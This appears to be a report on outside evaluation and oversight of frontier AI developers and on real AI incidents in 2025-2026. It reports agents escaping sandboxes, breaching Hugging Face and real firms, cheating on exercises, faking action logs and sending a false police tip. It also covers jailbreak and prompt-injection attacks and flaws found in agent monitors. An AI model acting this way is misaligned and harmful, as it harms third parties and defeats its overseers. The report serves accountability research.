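METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning during tests. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, though this evidence depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

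Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems can test a safeguard instead of relying on the company's description of it. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Because one or two people found flaws at each company within weeks, a company's statement that it monitors its agents is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a capable agent.

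Outsiders can't check some promises. For example, developers say they avoid training on a model's chain of thought, but the evidence is in their training records. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August risk report discusses the company exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", as well as unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself, and nobody could tell whether the list was complete without searching its records.

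### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them, which would make the test useless for later models. But developers usually won't hand over their weights so that evaluators can run the questions privately.

In August 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, tried a "double-blind" test on Google's Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the test hid AVERI's prompts from Google and Gemini's weights from AVERI. It relied on hardware attestation, in which a machine gives cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Google could also hide agreed parts of its code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

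The method would be especially useful for jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, since it would stop a developer from preparing for the exact attacks. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, so the method isn't yet a complete solution. The public learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and published no score.

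### Who tested the newest models

Outside evaluators tested most of the leading models of autumn 2026 before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR contributed to Anthropic's November system card, and the institute also tested GPT-6 Astra. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but its publications list included none for Astra as of early November.

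Pre-release testing can be quite limited. Mowshowitz quotes METR as finding that Mythos 5.2 is a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and probably can't fully automate Anthropic's research. METR based its findings partly on Anthropic's own report of the model's results on internal benchmarks. Mowshowitz got the impression that METR couldn't run many tests and was close to relying on anecdotes. METR had also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its results don't apply exactly to the released model.

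METR's longer projects in 2026 gave it much more to work with:

| Project | Company | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | One month, to 16 March | Internal models, their full reasoning, non-public evidence |
| Attacks on agent monitoring | Anthropic | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems |
| Attacks on agent monitoring | OpenAI | Three weeks | Internal misalignment monitoring |
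| Speed of AI research | Anthropic | 11 weeks, to 29 October | Data on training and computing, unreleased models' results, private risk report, staff interviews |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusual because it covers four companies at once. It examines whether AI agents used inside a company could cause harm on purpose, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

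That statement makes the companies' control over publication much less worrying, but it doesn't help with companies that didn't take part. These include xAI and the Chinese developers, which got some of the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index.

### External review of Anthropic's risk reports

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report. Anthropic says the trust must also approve the reviewer. This makes it harder for executives to pick a sympathetic one. But the power to request a review is weaker than a requirement that every report have one, and the reviewer still depends on the company for evidence.

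METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports before this change. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. In March 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and said it would publish an updated review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion (METR, 2026). Reviewers need such a policy because a company could otherwise get approval for one text and publish another.

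The clearest disagreement came in May, over the part of the February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, but METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

METR wanted the staff survey to be larger and to ask better questions. The survey's framing could also have affected the answers, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its argument, Anthropic had also given too little attention to the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all the work alone.

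According to METR, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The public report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outsider with only the public version could have objected that this evidence was missing but couldn't have judged its quality.

By the end of the year the objection about partial automation looked well founded.

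### A dispute over how fast Anthropic is moving

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this means progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. An engineer who writes code five times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, so her productivity could rise a lot without the rate of progress doubling.

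Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

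METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The report could have done so without making a false statement, since a reader told only that a factor was less than two might have imagined 1.3 even if it was 1.97.

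METR published its own estimate on the same day, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number:

1. Plot the index scores of Anthropic's models against time, including models it has not released.
2. Measure how fast the scores rose before October 2025 and how fast they have risen since.
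3. Divide the second rate by the first.

For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year afterwards, the result would be 1.9. METR's actual result was also 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's October card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could have plotted.

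METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in progress to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

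Mowshowitz uses METR's report to argue that Anthropic couldn't be confident in its November card's conclusion that using Mythos 5.2 was not doubling the pace of its research. He puts the relevant estimate at a factor of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data gave at least 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

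He is right about the confidence, but the numbers don't show whether the threshold was met. They measure the whole acceleration, while Anthropic's statement was about the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At the same share, AI's contribution would reach 2 if the whole acceleration were 2.25, which is well inside METR's interval. METR's baseline may also be wrong for this purpose, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while version 3.0 of the policy referred to progress between 2018 and 2024.

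The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and isn't confident in this conclusion.

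Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had the full evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team.

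Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster, worsening the risk METR was studying. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a much weaker one for replacing 1.97 with "less than two" in a public report, since the exact number doesn't help competitors with their research.

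### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. It says they will have deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. OpenAI then made a matching promise.

McCandlish says that METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were part of a project that began well before the promise and is separate from it. The three-week exercise at OpenAI in October resembles embedding, but METR doesn't describe it as part of OpenAI's pledge.

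Neither company appears to have published the terms on which embedded evaluators will work, including who pays them. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators. Anthropic says the proposal will cover their funding, the access they need and how to protect their independence, and will draw on its experience of working with them. But the proposal could still leave out what Anthropic's own evaluators can see.

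The terms of the arrangement matter more than the evaluator's title. An evaluator with a desk and a staff badge could still have to ask permission for every document. The pledge would mean much more if the evaluators could choose what to investigate, search records without telling the team concerned, and publish their conclusions even when the company disagrees. It would also help if the company had to explain publicly any decision to end the arrangement early. A permanent evaluator could also notice a safeguard being switched off in a busy week, which a visiting evaluator might miss because they see the company only briefly, often at a time the company chose.

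### Audit rules

Almost all of this access is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were involved.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different ways to build an auditing system. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules would matter more as auditing became a business.

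KSL notes that the federal government has preferred to encourage companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It could still spread auditing to companies that have had little of it, such as xAI. But an auditor who only confirms that a company follows its own procedures would add little to what the company already discloses in its system cards.

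### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Critics of these arrangements worry that an evaluator who needs a company's permission to work will avoid upsetting it. METR replies that it takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies. It does accept free access and tokens (credit for using the models), which it says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These are worth money, and losing them would inconvenience an organisation that builds its tools around them.

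Access probably puts more pressure on evaluators than money does, because a company unhappy with a review can choose not to invite the reviewer back. So far Anthropic has done the opposite. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and by August had what it called "unprecedented access" to internal data. METR then published two documents that embarrassed the company shortly before its share sale. This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, but weaker evidence about other evaluators or about companies that invite nobody.

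METR's other protection is its right to disclose redactions. METR redacted some details from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing and said that none of it affected the conclusions. For the November report on Anthropic, METR said that much of the important evidence was missing. Readers can therefore give the Anthropic report less weight as public evidence, even though METR had far more access for that report.

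Government institutes don't depend on companies for money, but they usually depend on them for early access, and their governments may also have reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI company. Common standards could help all evaluators resist pressure. METR (2025) points to one called AEF-1, which sets expectations for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If most evaluators refused to work below such a standard, a company couldn't get easier terms by switching evaluators.

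Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator who holds a company's secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit is unlikely to be as well defended as the companies it examines, so having evaluators work on the company's own systems may be safer than sending them copies. However, this also lets the company watch what they look at.

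## What real incidents show

Testers and evaluators decide in advance what to look for. Real incidents can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test. There are two kinds of incident, and they support different conclusions. In the first, outsiders attack or misuse a released model, which provides evidence about its defences. In the second, a developer's own AI agents get into systems they were not supposed to access.

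### Attacks on released models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some Claude users. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

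The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. A typical jailbreak test would miss this because it measures how a model responds to plainly forbidden requests. Many of the attackers' requests could have come from an honest security tester, so a model that refused every request in such a test might still have helped them. To detect the campaign, Anthropic had to look at who was making the requests and what the tasks would accomplish together. Its monitoring caught the group only after the attacks had begun.

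Almost everything known about Claude's role comes from Anthropic, including the estimate of 80% to 90%. That figure is also hard to interpret, because a few human decisions about which target to attack next could matter more than thousands of automated steps.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how prompt injection can work in a real product. Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security revealed that an attacker could email a worker hidden instructions. Copilot might later read them while answering an unrelated question and follow them, sending private data out. The worker didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

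For the attack to work, the model had to follow the instructions in the email, Microsoft's filter had to miss the email, and Copilot had to automatically load a link that carried the data to the attacker. Preventing Copilot from loading such links automatically would have protected customers even if the model still followed the instructions. A model's attack success rate doesn't indicate whether the product around it can leak data this way.

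In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes further misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that people focus too much on AI finding new software flaws, when attackers can use AI at every stage of an attack to work faster and with fewer resources. The company tries to estimate how much more harm each attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. This estimate is more relevant than a benchmark score, but it requires guessing what the attacker would have managed alone.

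### Break-ins by developers' own agents

The best-known incidents of 2026 test whether developers notice, understand and disclose failures. They do not measure resistance to attackers, because no outsider was attacking the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some safeguards to measure what their models could do, so the incidents also don't show how the versions sold to customers would behave.

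In July OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used a shared software store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data, then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

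Many of the agents were stuck on exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

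OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

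The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
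- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after realising that the system was real.

The research model was the newest of the three, so this pattern may reflect improvement. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that a misconfigured test can't explain. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

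On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases, some involving government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company's agents had exploited basic software flaws, got around restrictions on public data and submitted forms they should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Claude agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

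The agent that sent the fake police tip had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nothing explicitly barred it from submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. It therefore did harm without breaking its explicit instructions, and could have passed a test that checked only for rule-breaking.

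### How long it took to find and disclose them

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic, while compiling records for METR |
| Break-ins by three other Claude models | From April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
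| OpenAI agents' first message board and internet access | From 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026, but without grasping its significance | By 26 August 2026 | An internal OpenAI team |
| Hugging Face breach | 10–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Late September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic |

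Developers can't rely on victims to raise the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and might never have found out without Anthropic's review. Hugging Face, however, announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop its agents. A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the board. They had the software store rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's problem was therefore partly poor internal communication, which no test of a model would reveal.

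Anthropic quickly disclosed the July cases once it had found them. It identified all three by 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. It was much slower with the false tip. Philadelphia police heard about it nearly 12 weeks after the tip arrived, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before Anthropic found the case, but it then took at least several days to tell the police.

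Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions could be fair, since an act can be serious without causing much damage. The administration said it would require AI companies to notify affected parties, in addition to the state and European reporting duties described earlier.

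### Company accounts and outside accounts

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

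METR and OpenAI broadly agree about what happened but differ on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal answers. The motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not stop an agent that already has an answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

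METR found that agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked commands, though only on a small scale. This matters to anyone who relies on monitoring, because investigators need a record that the agents can't alter.

The outside account has large gaps. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source on the warning signs in May. METR also had to use AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

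OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations in which outsiders could rerun the models, interview staff and search training data.

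Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated further. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. By September it had identified two alignment problems. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic considered these cases more serious than similar behaviour described in its earlier system cards. It deserves credit for revising its account, but its July explanation was more reassuring than the evidence supported.

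The evidence about what Claude believed is also weak. The Record points out that Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning, which its own researchers had found was often unfaithful. After the January incident, Anthropic also questioned Opus 4.6 about it. 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise and 21% as a real machine included in it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. These answers fit the model's original reasoning, but if that reasoning misreported its beliefs, the later answers could too.

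Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the testing software prevented it from stopping, and it then attacked the outside system. OpenAI's agents also persisted with exercises that appeared impossible. Giving agents an accepted way to give up might prevent some incidents at both companies, whatever the models believe about their surroundings.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish METR's full findings and a complete timeline. They also complained that the company had not provided information they had already requested. It is unclear whether METR has finished its investigation.

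### Anthropic's changed risk rating

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less certain after the incidents, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

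The incidents should have reduced Anthropic's confidence, because serious misbehaviour had gone unnoticed in its records for months. The company gives no numerical range for "low" or "very low", so outsiders can't tell how much its estimate changed. It also disclosed the fourth break-in and its findings on biased reasoning about four weeks after the new rating, so readers couldn't consider them when the rating came out.

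The August report includes a review written by Mythos 5, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code. Such a review might find errors that people missed. But Mythos 5's reasoning had also led it to treat the real internet as a simulation, so its approval would be poor evidence that the company's argument is sound.

### What incident counts cannot show

Companies count incidents in different ways. The Hugging Face breach is usually treated as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents, because four of the runs affected the same organisation. Counting agents or runs would give a very different comparison from counting victims.

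An incident count also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. It later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and had found four in total, or one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The lower rate does not mean Claude had become 2,500 times safer, because the wider search probably included many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to break into anything. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could reach the internet and was stuck on its task.

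All four cases came from tests built by Irregular, so they probably share a cause and can't be treated as four independent signs of how Claude behaves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also cautioned that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, two in nine days, "do not establish an industry pattern".

Developers that search harder for incidents will usually report more of them. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and one finds eight while the other finds one. The first looks eight times worse, although its monitoring is much better. Even a thorough search can miss cases. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review overlooked a separate batch of transcripts that contained the January break-in.

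Public databases add another difficulty because some entries describe documents or warnings instead of new events. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, has an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August risk report. Counting both that entry and the break-ins behind it would count some events twice.

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company's count of incidents is too low. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider reports that the research lab Transluce separately detected a failed, unsophisticated attack on the Department of Education's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. If outsiders keep finding cases that a developer has not reported, its monitoring is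 probably missing others. But outsiders see only the systems they watch, and they may be unable to prove who runs an agent they detect.
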